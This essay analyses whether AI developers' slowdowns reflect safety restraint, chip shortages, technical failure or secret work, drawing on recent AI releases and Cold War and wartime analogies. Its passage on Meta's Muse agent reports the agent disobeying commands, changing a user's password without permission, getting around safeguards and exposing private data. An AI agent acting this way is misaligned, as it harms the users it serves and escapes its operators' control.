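Anthropic's shortage was milder than that, because it could have offered Mythos at a high price to anyone willing to pay and taken the chips from less profitable work. Suppose that only half of the 70 developers with a shortage and no safety choice would withhold, and the rest would release at a high price. Then 95 developers withhold, and 60 of them (63%) made a safety choice. Among the 65 of these that have a shortage, 30 (46%) made a safety choice, which is still well above the 30% we started from. A mild shortage is a weaker rival explanation, so withholding remains some evidence of a safety choice even after we confirm the shortage.

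### When the shortage prompts the safety claim

The example assumes that shortage and caution are unrelated, but a shortage may be the reason that a company starts talking about safety.

A developer with a shortage could insincerely give safety as its reason, because telling investors that it ran out of chips is embarrassing, while saying that its model is too powerful is flattering. If every developer with a shortage did this, a safety announcement would add nothing to the figures in the table, because the 70 developers with only a shortage would make the same statement as the cautious ones. If those 70 would all admit to the shortage, a safety announcement would prove that the developer had held back for safety. The share that would lie is presumably somewhere in between, and it depends on how likely a company is to be caught. Lying about a model's abilities is risky when a government institute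 has tested the model, but a company with two real reasons can lie about which mattered most at much less risk.

A shortage could also make a company sincerely more cautious. Staff who want to delay a release will win the argument more often when the company couldn't serve many customers anyway. If half of the developers with a shortage make a safety choice, but only a tenth of the others do, the share across all 200 developers is still 30%. When a developer withholds its model, the probability that it made a safety choice is then 60 out of 110, or 55%. Confirming the shortage lowers that probability only to 50%.

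On these numbers, discovering the shortage barely weakens the safety explanation. But that should not reassure a rival much, because caution that depends on a shortage may end once the chips arrive.

### Amodei's answer and the June release

In an interview published on June 17, Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked Amodei about Anthropic's overloaded servers and whether the company was "playing catch up" (*Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). He replied that Anthropic had not bought too little compute "by any reasonable standard". He said it had planned for compute to grow tenfold in a year, but its revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter alone.

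This suggests Anthropic's forecast may have been sensible, but it also makes a shortage in April more likely. Tenfold growth in a year is about 1.8 times per quarter. If the need for compute grew in step with revenue, Anthropic needed about 1.7 times as much by the end of March as it had planned for.

Amodei also said that withholding Mythos had hurt Anthropic commercially. That is plausible, but a worse shortage would have made the harm smaller. If all its chips were already in use, Anthropic could have sold Mythos widely only by serving other customers less, so withholding it would have lost Anthropic only the extra profit Mythos could earn on the same chips.

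On June 9, eight days before the interview was published, Anthropic put a model called Fable 5 on general sale, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, with safeguards added. When someone asks for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, Fable 5 passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards, and Anthropic kept it for selected organizations. About 150 organizations had received Mythos Preview by then, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026).

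The terms of sale showed clear signs of a shortage. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra charge only until June 22, after which they would have to buy credits. Anthropic said it would restore the model to its subscription plans when it had "sufficient capacity". Businesses that paid by usage had full access, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Thompson's argument in April had implied this arrangement, in which the company sells by the token and avoids giving subscribers unlimited use for a flat fee.

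But a shortage doesn't explain the difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They use the same underlying model, so they should cost about the same to run, yet Anthropic sold one to the public and restricted the other. A company trying to save compute limits how much people use its model, but Anthropic also limited what they could use it for, restricting the kinds of request it had called dangerous. In April, in a passage Willison quotes, Anthropic had said that it needed better safeguards before it could offer models of this class widely, and that it would try those safeguards first on a new Opus model. The June release broadly followed that plan.

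If high prices and a restriction on subscribers were enough to ration Fable 5 in June, Anthropic could perhaps have rationed Mythos Preview the same way in April. This suggests that the shortage alone wouldn't have kept Mythos Preview off the market.

The main objection is that Anthropic may have gained a lot of compute in the intervening two months. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* relays a theory that "huge new compute deals" made the June release possible. The deal Anthropic announced in April with Google and the chip company Broadcom can't have done so, because its roughly 3.5 gigawatts don't start arriving until 2027. But Anthropic could have found capacity elsewhere, and nobody outside the company knows how much it had in either month.

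Anthropic probably had both reasons, since it is hard to understand the restrictions on Mythos 5 without a real concern about hacking, or the terms for Fable 5 without a shortage. The calculation that assumes a milder shortage therefore fits the case better than the first one. It remains unclear how long Anthropic would have waited with plenty of chips. If it could have served everyone in April, it would have faced much stronger commercial pressure to finish its safeguards by May.

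In June, after using Fable 5 and finding it extremely impressive, Thompson wrote that he could accept that the cautious release had been justified. He had learned something about the danger, which made a safety choice more plausible, but nothing new about Anthropic's chips. He could therefore change his mind about the caution without withdrawing what he had written about the shortage.

Shortly after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, apparently because someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. A foreign competitor looking only at what it could buy would have found no Mythos-class model on general sale either in April or after the order, but the second absence was due to the order rather than to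 Anthropic's caution or its supply of chips.

### Why China is behind

Amodei thinks American companies have room to slow down by about as much as they are ahead of Chinese ones. Whether that lead will last depends on its cause. If Chinese companies are behind because they lack chips, getting more chips would shrink the lead. If they have decided that the most advanced models aren't worth the money, the lead could disappear whenever they change their minds.

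Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organization GovAI, considers the shortage of advanced chips and memory the binding constraint on Chinese developers, meaning that more of anything else would do little good until it eases. In an analysis for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Qian treats power as a lesser constraint. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, although industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Cheap power helps Chinese developers run less efficient chips, but it can't replace the advanced chips and memory they lack.

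Chinese developers also have fewer researchers and pay them less. DeepSeek, one of the best known, had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and Qian puts salaries at roughly an eighth of those at American companies. Of 100 leading Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. The chip shortage causes part of this shortage of researchers, because researchers prefer to work where they have the compute to try out their ideas. Chips and talent are therefore not fully separate causes of China's lag.

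More chips wouldn't immediately remove the lag. SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and projects that it will take 55% by late 2026. Post-training also needs specialized data, such as tasks whose answers can be graded reliably, and Qian says the Chinese industry that supplies this data is at a very early stage.

Some of the lag might instead reflect a preference for applications. Beijing's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for spreading AI through the economy, and a government that mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals may not care about having the world's best model. Chinese companies are also strong in cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

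Deliberate restraint fits the Chinese government better than it fits the country's leading developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. If that is true, these companies badly wanted better models than they could easily train themselves. The accusation isn't decisive evidence, because a company that only wanted a good, cheap product would also benefit from distillation, and Anthropic is a competitor that supports export controls.

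The preference may also result from the shortage. A company that can't get enough chips to compete at the frontier has good reason to focus on applications, and after a few years that may look like a strategy it chose freely. To know whether it was, we would have to see what the company did with a large supply of chips.

Beijing has turned down some chips that Washington allowed, which complicates the case for export controls as the cause. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American rules. Beijing wants a domestic chip industry that doesn't depend on American permission, and Chinese chipmakers need customers.

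Part of China's shortage therefore results from Beijing's own choice. A developer whose regulator forbids it to buy Nvidia's chips is as constrained as one blocked by Washington, but the country as a whole could have had those chips and declined them. By the definitions used for companies, that part of the slowdown is closer to self-serving restraint, because Beijing accepted slower progress for a while in the hope of a stronger position later, and concern about the dangers of AI played little part in the decision.

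Only a limited part of China's chip shortage is Beijing's choice. Beijing can refuse only chips that Washington allows to be sold to China, and Washington does not allow the best ones, so Beijing's decision accounts at most for the difference between the permitted American chips and the Chinese ones that replace them. Export controls are probably the largest single cause of the shortage, and Beijing's refusals add to it. A preference for applications explains less, at least for companies such as DeepSeek that plainly want to compete at the frontier.

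American chip controls and Beijing's instructions to companies not to buy can both slow Chinese AI progress, which makes the effect of American policy hard to judge. If Washington relaxed its controls while Beijing still told companies not to buy, Chinese progress might hardly change, and an American official could wrongly conclude that chips had never mattered. Chinese developers could also speed up without any change in American policy if Beijing allowed the purchases.

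### DeepSeek's missing R2

DeepSeek's R1 model unsettled American technology companies in January 2025, and the delay of its successor, R2, drew close attention. Reuters reported in February that DeepSeek had planned to release R2 by early May. It had not done so by the end of May, and the press offered two explanations.

In June 2025, The Information reported that Liang was not satisfied with R2's performance and that his engineers were still working on it. It also reported that a shortage of Nvidia chips in China, caused by American export rules, could make it hard for customers to adopt the model once it was released. On this account, the delay was due to a technical failure, or simply a high standard, and the shortage would affect only the model's later adoption.

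The Financial Times gave a different emphasis in August. It reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's, but that DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on them, even with Huawei engineers helping at its offices. The company went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept trying to use Huawei's for inference (running the finished model). The newspaper also reported that preparing the data had taken longer than expected.

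Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and they can both be true. Failed training runs would leave Liang with a model he didn't like, and a source close to him might describe his disappointment while one closer to the hardware described the chips. The cause still matters to a rival, because DeepSeek could recover from trouble with Huawei's chips as soon as it returned to Nvidia, while a failure of its methods might last longer. The delay is also partly political, since DeepSeek might never have attempted the change without the official encouragement.

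DeepSeek has never released a model called R2. It released V3.1 in August 2025 and V3.2 in December, and both could either answer directly or first reason at length, as the separate R series had been designed to do. V4 followed in 2026. Some of the apparent delay may therefore reflect a change in how DeepSeek organized its products, with observers waiting for a model under a name the company had stopped using. DeepSeek had also never publicly committed to the May date.

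V4 shows that whatever held up R2 was not a permanent barrier, but DeepSeek could have overcome it by fixing its methods, gaining access to more Nvidia chips or learning to use Huawei's. To tell which it did, a rival would need to know which chips DeepSeek used to train V4 and when it obtained them.

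## Technical failure and scaling limits as an explanation

Long before V4 appeared, DeepSeek's competitors could tell from their own work that whatever was delaying R2 had not stopped everyone, because American companies kept releasing better models through 2025. A failure of this kind is local, which means it comes from one developer's code, data, chips or decisions. A general scaling limit comes from the technology itself and eventually affects every developer that relies on the same method.

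A rival needs to know whether a slowdown comes from a local failure, which gives the rival a chance to pull ahead, or from a general limit, which means its own progress is about to slow as well.

### Using rivals as a test

A developer's rivals will also run into any general technical limit. If they keep advancing, either the failure was specific to that developer or the developer chose to slow down.

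This test can be strong, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose that a developer has a 20% chance of stalling in any half-year for reasons of its own, and an 80% chance if it has reached a general limit. One company stalls while its three rivals keep advancing. The probability that all three rivals advance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, without a general limit, and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, with one. The likelihood ratio is 64 to 1 against a general limit, so an observer who gave even odds before seeing the rivals' progress should be about 98% sure that there isn't one. This doesn't show whether the company failed or held back, because its rivals would have advanced in both cases.

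The calculation assumes that the three rivals are independent, use the same method and have got as far as the company that stalled. In practice, rivals often use different methods or haven't got as far.

| Why one developer slowed | Rivals using the same method | Rivals using another method |
|---|---|---|
| Local technical failure | Keep advancing | Keep advancing |
| Restraint by that developer alone | Keep advancing | Keep advancing |
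| Limit of one method | Stall when they reach it | Keep advancing |
| Limit of the whole field | Stall when they reach it | Stall when they reach it |
| Shortage that affects everyone | Slow down together | Slow down together |
| Restraint agreed by everyone | Slow down together | Slow down together |

When developers use different methods, a rival's progress shows only that some method can still produce gains. The developer that stalled may have reached the limit of its own method, and may need a year to switch.

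When all the companies slow down together, the test can't distinguish a scaling limit from a worldwide shortage of memory chips or an agreement to slow down. This is a problem for supporters of such an agreement, because from outside it would look as if the technology had reached its limits. The companies could tell the difference because each would know whether it had tried to go further, but a government relying on release dates could not.

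Rivals that are behind the leaders provide little evidence about scaling limits. Progress by Chinese developers, for instance, shows that they can reach the level the leaders reached last year, which nobody doubted. It would be more informative if several rivals caught up with the leaders and then stopped at the same point.

A developer can also test for a limit without comparing itself to rivals, by training a series of small models and extrapolating. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute grows, roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore lowers the remaining error by about 11%. A large model that does much worse than this trend predicts suggests either a fault in the training run or a limit. But the trend itself implies diminishing returns, since each further 11% reduction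 takes ten times as much compute as the last, so a report that a company is getting "diminishing returns" is not by itself evidence that anything has changed.

### The missing large models of 2024

According to TIME, Reuters and Bloomberg reported diminishing returns at the leading AI companies in November 2024, and The Information reported that Orion, an unreleased OpenAI model, had fallen short of expectations in internal tests. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the bigger-is-better approach, said the field had hit a wall. Altman replied that "there is no wall", and Anthropic said it had seen no departure from the scaling laws.

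Nearly everyone quoted had an interest in the answer. Amodei said Anthropic would have failed deeply as a company if it could not produce more powerful models. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said the gains from bigger models had leveled off. But he had just founded a company with much less compute than its competitors, and a scaling limit would have helped it catch up.

Comparing OpenAI with its rivals at first suggested a general limit on scaling. Anthropic had promised a new version of Opus, its largest model, by the end of the year, but Amodei now declined to give a date. Google had not updated Ultra, its largest. Including OpenAI's Orion, three companies' largest models were late or disappointing at the same time.

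Anthropic and OpenAI were still improving their smaller models, though. Anthropic had updated its mid-sized model, Sonnet, until it was better than the larger Opus. OpenAI's o1-preview, apparently built on a model about the same size as GPT-4, beat its predecessor on several tests because it reasoned for longer before answering. If there was a limit, it was on one method, scaling up pretraining.

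OpenAI's Orion may have kept up with the scaling trend and still disappointed people who expected more. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, which let outsiders test it. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow drew a trend line through eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, the largest of which had about 400 times as many parameters as the smallest, and extended it to predict what ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute should achieve. GPT-4.5 did at least that well. This is a rough check, because a line fitted to one company's models may not apply to another's. But it fits with what Jaime Sevilla, the director of the research organization Epoch AI, told TIME. He said the people he had talked to at OpenAI and Anthropic had extremely high expectations and thought AI would already be able to write a PhD thesis.

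A shortage of chips could also have explained the wait for a successor to GPT-4. Sevilla pointed out that GPT-4 had used about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3, and that another hundredfold increase might take a million chips, more than any existing cluster had. GPT-4 had come out 33 months after GPT-3, and only 19 months had passed since then.

GPT-4.5 seems to have been a commercial failure more than a scientific one. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. More pretraining still made models better, but the same money now brought a bigger improvement when spent elsewhere. A developer can therefore reach a scaling limit simply because a cheaper method becomes available.

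### GPT-5 and the plateau that Washington saw

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, after more than two years of anticipation. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford reported that the testers he trusted generally agreed the model was an incremental improvement. The mathematician Daniel Litt didn't find it noticeably better at mathematics. The Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote two days after the release that predictions of a rapid take-off had been wrong and that the leading models were clustering at similar levels of performance.

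Clustering is a poor sign of a plateau, because models can be close together whether they are all improving quickly or have all stalled. To tell whether the models had stopped improving, Sacks would have had to compare them with the models of a year earlier.

People also misread GPT-5 because of its name. Each earlier whole-number version had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, so they assumed GPT-5 had too, and took its modest results as proof that such increases no longer worked. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, so GPT-5's results don't show whether another hundredfold increase would work.

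Epoch AI explains the decision by the relative cost of pretraining and post-training. In its round figures, GPT-4.5's pretraining cost $200 million and its post-training $2 million, so tripling the pretraining would have cost another $400 million, compared with $4 million for tripling the post-training. After researchers developed new reasoning techniques around September 2024, tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that those techniques let a developer match the old performance with about a tenth of the pretraining, for a total of $22 million instead of $202 million.

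OpenAI might have done better still by applying the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, training data and compute for experiments to do this, and was under pressure from competitors to release something. GPT-5's modest size was therefore due partly to resource constraints and partly to a business decision, not to restraint, since OpenAI was trying to go as fast as it could. OpenAI also wasn't cutting back overall. Outside estimates suggest that its total spending on research compute, including experiments, probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

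OpenAI released the reasoning models o1 and o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Users who had tried o3 saw only the last part of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which was much larger as a whole.

Later progress rules out a general limit in 2024 or 2025. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed most of the hacking tasks that no model could do until a year earlier. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic also came after both of the supposed plateaus.

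More training compute did not cause that acceleration, so better methods may have been the main cause. That would fit Marcus's view that size alone was no longer enough. But a rival government that had relaxed because it expected progress to stop would gain little from being right about the limits of size.

Post-training won't stay a small share of training compute forever either. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match pretraining after eight months, and tripling it again would double the model's total training compute. Epoch AI therefore expected developers to return to larger training runs, though it said a lack of good data might prevent this. The next apparent plateau could well come during such a changeover, when one method has come to require a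 lot of compute and its replacement isn't ready.

### Meta's two delays

On September 15, 2026, a week after Meta launched Muse, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had delayed it for several months to work on safety and security. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) called Muse a model. Meta had delayed a model that spring, but reporters had given a different reason. Anyone who combined the two stories could easily have concluded that Zuckerberg was presenting a technical failure as caution.

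That model was code-named Avocado. According to *Meta delays rollout of new AI model after performance concerns*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, Meta had aimed to release it in mid-March but postponed it to at least May because it trailed the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing. It beat Google's model from the previous March but not the one from November. Meta's AI leaders discussed temporarily licensing Google's model. By the rival test, the failure was clearly local to Meta, because three competitors had already passed the level it couldn't reach.

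Meta released Avocado as Muse Spark on April 8, sooner than the report had suggested. A Meta executive concedes in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) that it was not a new state of the art. Fortune (2026) reports that it scored 89.5% on a test of PhD-level science questions, against 94.3% for Google's best model, but led on a difficult health test.

The Muse that Zuckerberg was writing about is an agent that uses a model to read a person's email, book travel and make payments. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, said Meta had a version it could have released in April, according to The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent*. In tests, the agent had sometimes disobeyed commands or led employees to buy from fraudulent websites, and Meta spent the following months on its safety features.

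So Zuckerberg's statement and the report about Avocado can both be true, because they describe different products. But weak performance may have delayed the agent as well. When Meta released Muse Spark, the model that was to power Muse, it acknowledged that the model lagged on long agentic tasks. The Decoder's *Meta's AI agent push is moving slower than Zuckerberg planned* reports that in July, halfway through the delay, Zuckerberg told employees that agents had not progressed as he had expected over the previous four months. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, insisted that Zuckerberg had meant the whole industry. NDTV's *Mata's New AI Agent Can Access Others Apps To Send Emails* reports that Muse had to meet minimum requirements for model performance, safety, security and privacy before release.

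There is decent evidence that safety was a real reason for the delay. The Information's *Inside Meta’s Efforts to Ensure Its Upcoming ‘Hatch’ AI Agent Won’t Go Rogue*, which uses the agent's internal name, described an extensive safety effort while Meta was still preparing the release. Zuckerberg therefore didn't invent the reason after the launch. The Indian Express article, which is unflattering to Zuckerberg, also attributes the delay to safety concerns.

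Its account of how the delay ended is less favorable to Meta. In August, an agent from a 14-person start-up called Instinct became popular, and three people with knowledge of a meeting that month said Zuckerberg declared Muse ready despite the risks. Wang and another executive knew that Muse had changed a user's password without permission in a recent test. Meta disputes that Instinct was the reason. In a Reuters interview carried by Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026), Shah said the extra work had brought Muse up to the "minimum bar" for release. That same week, employees were reporting serious security flaws, including a case in which Muse got around its safeguards and exposed someone's private photos. In November, BNN Bloomberg's *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described an employee who had never discussed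 banking with Muse but received two bank balances that he feared belonged to somebody else.

An agent that reveals bank balances is both unsafe and a bad product. The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra likewise made it both unsafe and a bad product. Zuckerberg made a similar point in his post, arguing that people won't use agents that don't do what they ask and that companies face heavy liability for harm. If he is right, Meta had good selfish reasons to wait, and most of the delay was ordinary product development rather than restraint.

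Meta's internal records could settle most of this, starting with how the April version did against each release requirement. If it passed on performance and failed on safety, Zuckerberg's account is right. If it failed on both, either failure would have been enough to delay the release, and he left out one of the reasons. What engineers changed between April and September would also help explain the delay, since a new underlying model would suggest a performance problem and new permission checks would suggest a safety problem. Finally, the rate of serious incidents in August would show whether Muse had met a fixed standard or whether Zuckerberg had lowered the standard because Instinct was gaining users. On the public evidence, safety concerns probably delayed Muse, and competition probably helped end the delay.

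### The Soviet Moon rocket

After American astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969, Soviet officials said their country had not been racing to get there and had preferred robotic probes because they were cheaper and put no lives at risk. The Soviet Union did send capable probes, including one that brought back lunar soil in 1970, and many people in the West believed the story. In 1974 the American newscaster Walter Cronkite said the Russians had never been in the race at all.

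The Soviet Union entered the race to the moon in August 1964, when a secret decree ordered a landing by 1967 or 1968. The plan depended on the N1, a rocket about as large as the American Saturn V. Its first stage had 30 engines, and the engineers never test-fired the complete stage on the ground, to save money and time. All four test launches failed, the first in February 1969 and the last in November 1972. On the second attempt, 17 days before the American landing, the rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad. The government stopped the program in 1974, and the Soviet press acknowledged it only in 1989.

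The Saturn V's success showed that a rocket of that size could work, so the rival test would have ruled out technical impossibility as an explanation. Determining whether the Soviet Union had failed or had never tried still required someone to see the Soviet rocket.

American reconnaissance satellites photographed the construction of the launch complex in the 1960s and an N1 on the pad in late 1967, and later pictures showed the damage from the explosion. The photographs were secret, so they didn't correct the public's impression. James Webb, who ran NASA until 1968, warned Congress about a giant Soviet rocket, but skeptics thought he was protecting his budget.

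Even American analysts with satellite photographs of the Soviet moon program misjudged its motive. In April 1968 an update to the National Intelligence Estimate, the joint assessment of the American intelligence agencies, projected a Soviet landing in late 1971 or 1972 and concluded that the program was "not intended to be competitive" with Apollo. The analysts were right that the Soviets were behind, but they wrongly inferred from the slow pace that Soviet leaders weren't trying to win. Those leaders had ordered a landing before the Americans' and were missing their deadlines. Satellites could show the state of the rocket and the launch pads, but not the order, which was on paper in Moscow.

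An observer of AI has less to go on than those analysts did, since a failed training run doesn't leave a wrecked launch pad.

### The German uranium project

Germany's army began investigating military uses of nuclear fission in 1939, but by 1945 German physicists had built neither a bomb nor a working reactor. Some of them later suggested that they had been reluctant to give Hitler such a weapon. Robert Jungk popularized this account in the 1950s in *Brighter than a Thousand Suns*. Thomas Powers went further in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), arguing that Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, had deliberately steered officials away from a bomb.

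The American bomb shows that physics did not rule out a German one. Historians have an unusually good source for judging whether German scientists failed to build one or were reluctant to. From July 1945, British intelligence held ten of the scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. When one of them wondered whether there were microphones, Heisenberg dismissed the idea, saying the British weren't that cunning. The British government released the transcripts in 1992.

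On August 6 the prisoners heard that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. Heisenberg at first refused to believe it. That evening he talked of needing a ton or more of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains an explosive chain reaction, although the Hiroshima bomb contained only about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. About a week later he gave his colleagues a much better calculation. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who edited the transcripts, took this as evidence that Heisenberg had never properly worked out how a bomb would function. He could hardly have chosen to withhold a weapon that he didn't believe anyone could build during the war.

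The same evening, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker said they had failed because "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Hahn replied that he didn't believe it. Another prisoner, Max von Laue, wrote in 1959 that Weizsäcker had led the discussions in which the group settled on its version of events. Laue added that he had heard nobody raise an ethical point of view.

The defenders also have some evidence. At Farm Hall, Hahn asked Heisenberg why he used to say that 50 kilograms would be enough, and a German army report of February 1942 gave a range of 10 to 100 kilograms. So someone in the project had once had roughly the right figure, and Heisenberg's confusion in August 1945 may only show that he had stopped thinking about the problem. When the armaments minister Albert Speer offered his support in June 1942, the physicists surprised him by asking for so little money, and Powers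 thinks they did this deliberately.

But a physicist who thought a bomb would take too long would also have asked for little, and Heisenberg gave this kind of explanation at Farm Hall. He said the German physicists would not have had the moral courage in the spring of 1942 to recommend that the government employ 120,000 men on the project. The American program did employ more than 100,000 people and cost about $2 billion. Germany was short of labor and was being bombed, and its physicists depended on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies sabotaged. The German army had also already judged that a bomb would not be ready in time. The physicists kept trying to build a reactor until the last weeks of the war, though Weizsäcker had pointed out in 1940 that a reactor could produce material for a bomb.

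A lack of resources and the physicists' own doubts that a bomb was feasible are enough to explain why Germany failed to build one. Some of the physicists may sincerely have been glad not to build it, as Hahn plainly was, but they never had to turn down a bomb they knew they could make. Heisenberg claimed less in print than his defenders did. He wrote in *Nature* in 1947 that circumstances had spared German physicists the decision whether to build a bomb.

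## Suspicion that the work continues in secret

A company or government watching a rival in peacetime can't lock up the rival's researchers and listen to them, as British intelligence did with Germany's physicists, so it has to consider that the rival may not have slowed down at all. An actor that conceals its work keeps it out of sight and also wants others to believe it has slowed down.

An actor can hide a whole program, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) counts 40 to 50 facilities in the program after 1972, some of which belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the program and repeatedly denied its existence to American and British leaders.

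An actor can also admit to the work but hide how well it is going. For example, an AI company could sell a mediocre model, use a far better one in-house and let its competitors think the mediocre one is its best.

A company can be open about its work and the result while withholding the details. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while five outside physicists decided what to do with it. In November the physicists said they were satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they published about a million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof, but not the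 written proof. Mathematicians had good reason to complain, but a competitor still knew what OpenAI's model had done. Every AI company keeps some of its methods to itself, so a rival that treats all secrecy as concealment will suspect every company.

### What it means to find nothing

A search that finds nothing is good evidence against hidden work only if it would probably have found the work.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival is secretly training a model during an announced pause. It investigates and finds nothing. If the investigation had a 20% chance of detecting secret training, it had an 80% chance of missing it. Assuming no false alarms, it was certain to find nothing if there was no training. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 to 1, so the probability of secret training falls to 0.8/1.8, or 44%. If the investigation had a 90% chance of detection, the ratio is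 0.1 to 1 and the probability falls to 0.1/1.1, or 9%.

Ten weak searches can be about as good as one strong one. If each has an 80% chance of missing secret work, the chance that all ten miss it is about 11%, provided the searches are independent. Ten satellite passes over the same data center are closer to a single search, because they all miss the same things.

The probability that work continues in secret also depends on how strongly a government suspected it before searching. A government that was 90% sure would still put it at 47% after the better search found nothing.

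The chance that a secret program will be detected is hard to estimate, and people can easily overestimate it. The Soviet biological weapons program had dozens of sites and violated the Biological Weapons Convention from 1975, when the treaty took effect. Its first defector, the director of a major research facility, did not come forward until 1989, about 14 years later.

### Models that customers can't use

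AI companies routinely use new models internally before releasing them, which gives their rivals a reason to be suspicious. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* reports that the company had no plans to release it, or a similar model, in the coming months. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) describes results that OpenAI obtained with an internal version of Astra and published a month before customers could use the model.

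OpenAI already had a more capable model when GPT-6 Astra went on sale. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company's account of hearing rumors on September 1 that someone had solved two famous problems. Encouraged by a "step change in performance of our internal model", it set agents to work on problems of that kind. After 88 hours, on September 5, they had a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a million-dollar prize. The agents must therefore have started before Astra reached its first customers on September 3. According to ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026), OpenAI described the model they used as "significantly more capable" than Astra. A competitor that tested Astra on September 3 and assumed it was OpenAI's best model would have been wrong.

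On October 6, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented a much larger set of results from the company's internal model and said the company was working to release the model responsibly. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of results. The model was still not public on November 29, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI had therefore kept the model for at least twelve weeks without selling it.

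OpenAI advertised what the model could do, so this was not concealment. But competitors learned about the gap only because OpenAI chose to tell them. If it had kept quiet, they would have seen Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and could have mistaken the difference between the two for the company's real pace.

A developer can also exaggerate what it has in private. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how the Soviet military, believing it was behind in the early 1970s, tried to convince American planners that it was more advanced than it was. An AI company that had fallen behind might hint at a secret model for the same reason. Lean proofs are a good defense against this kind of bluff because anyone can run the check. About 42% of OpenAI's main results had a Lean proof. The company withdrew three manuscripts after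 experts found a significant error.

 

A valid proof doesn't show how much help the model had. Infobae reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, and that OpenAI denied it.

The October manuscripts were also poor evidence of when the work took place. OpenAI had already said in September that an internal model had solved more than 100 open problems, so the model could have produced many of the results before the company's 11-day pause. A suspicious rival might have concluded that the model had kept working during the pause, because OpenAI published the manuscripts five days after it ended.

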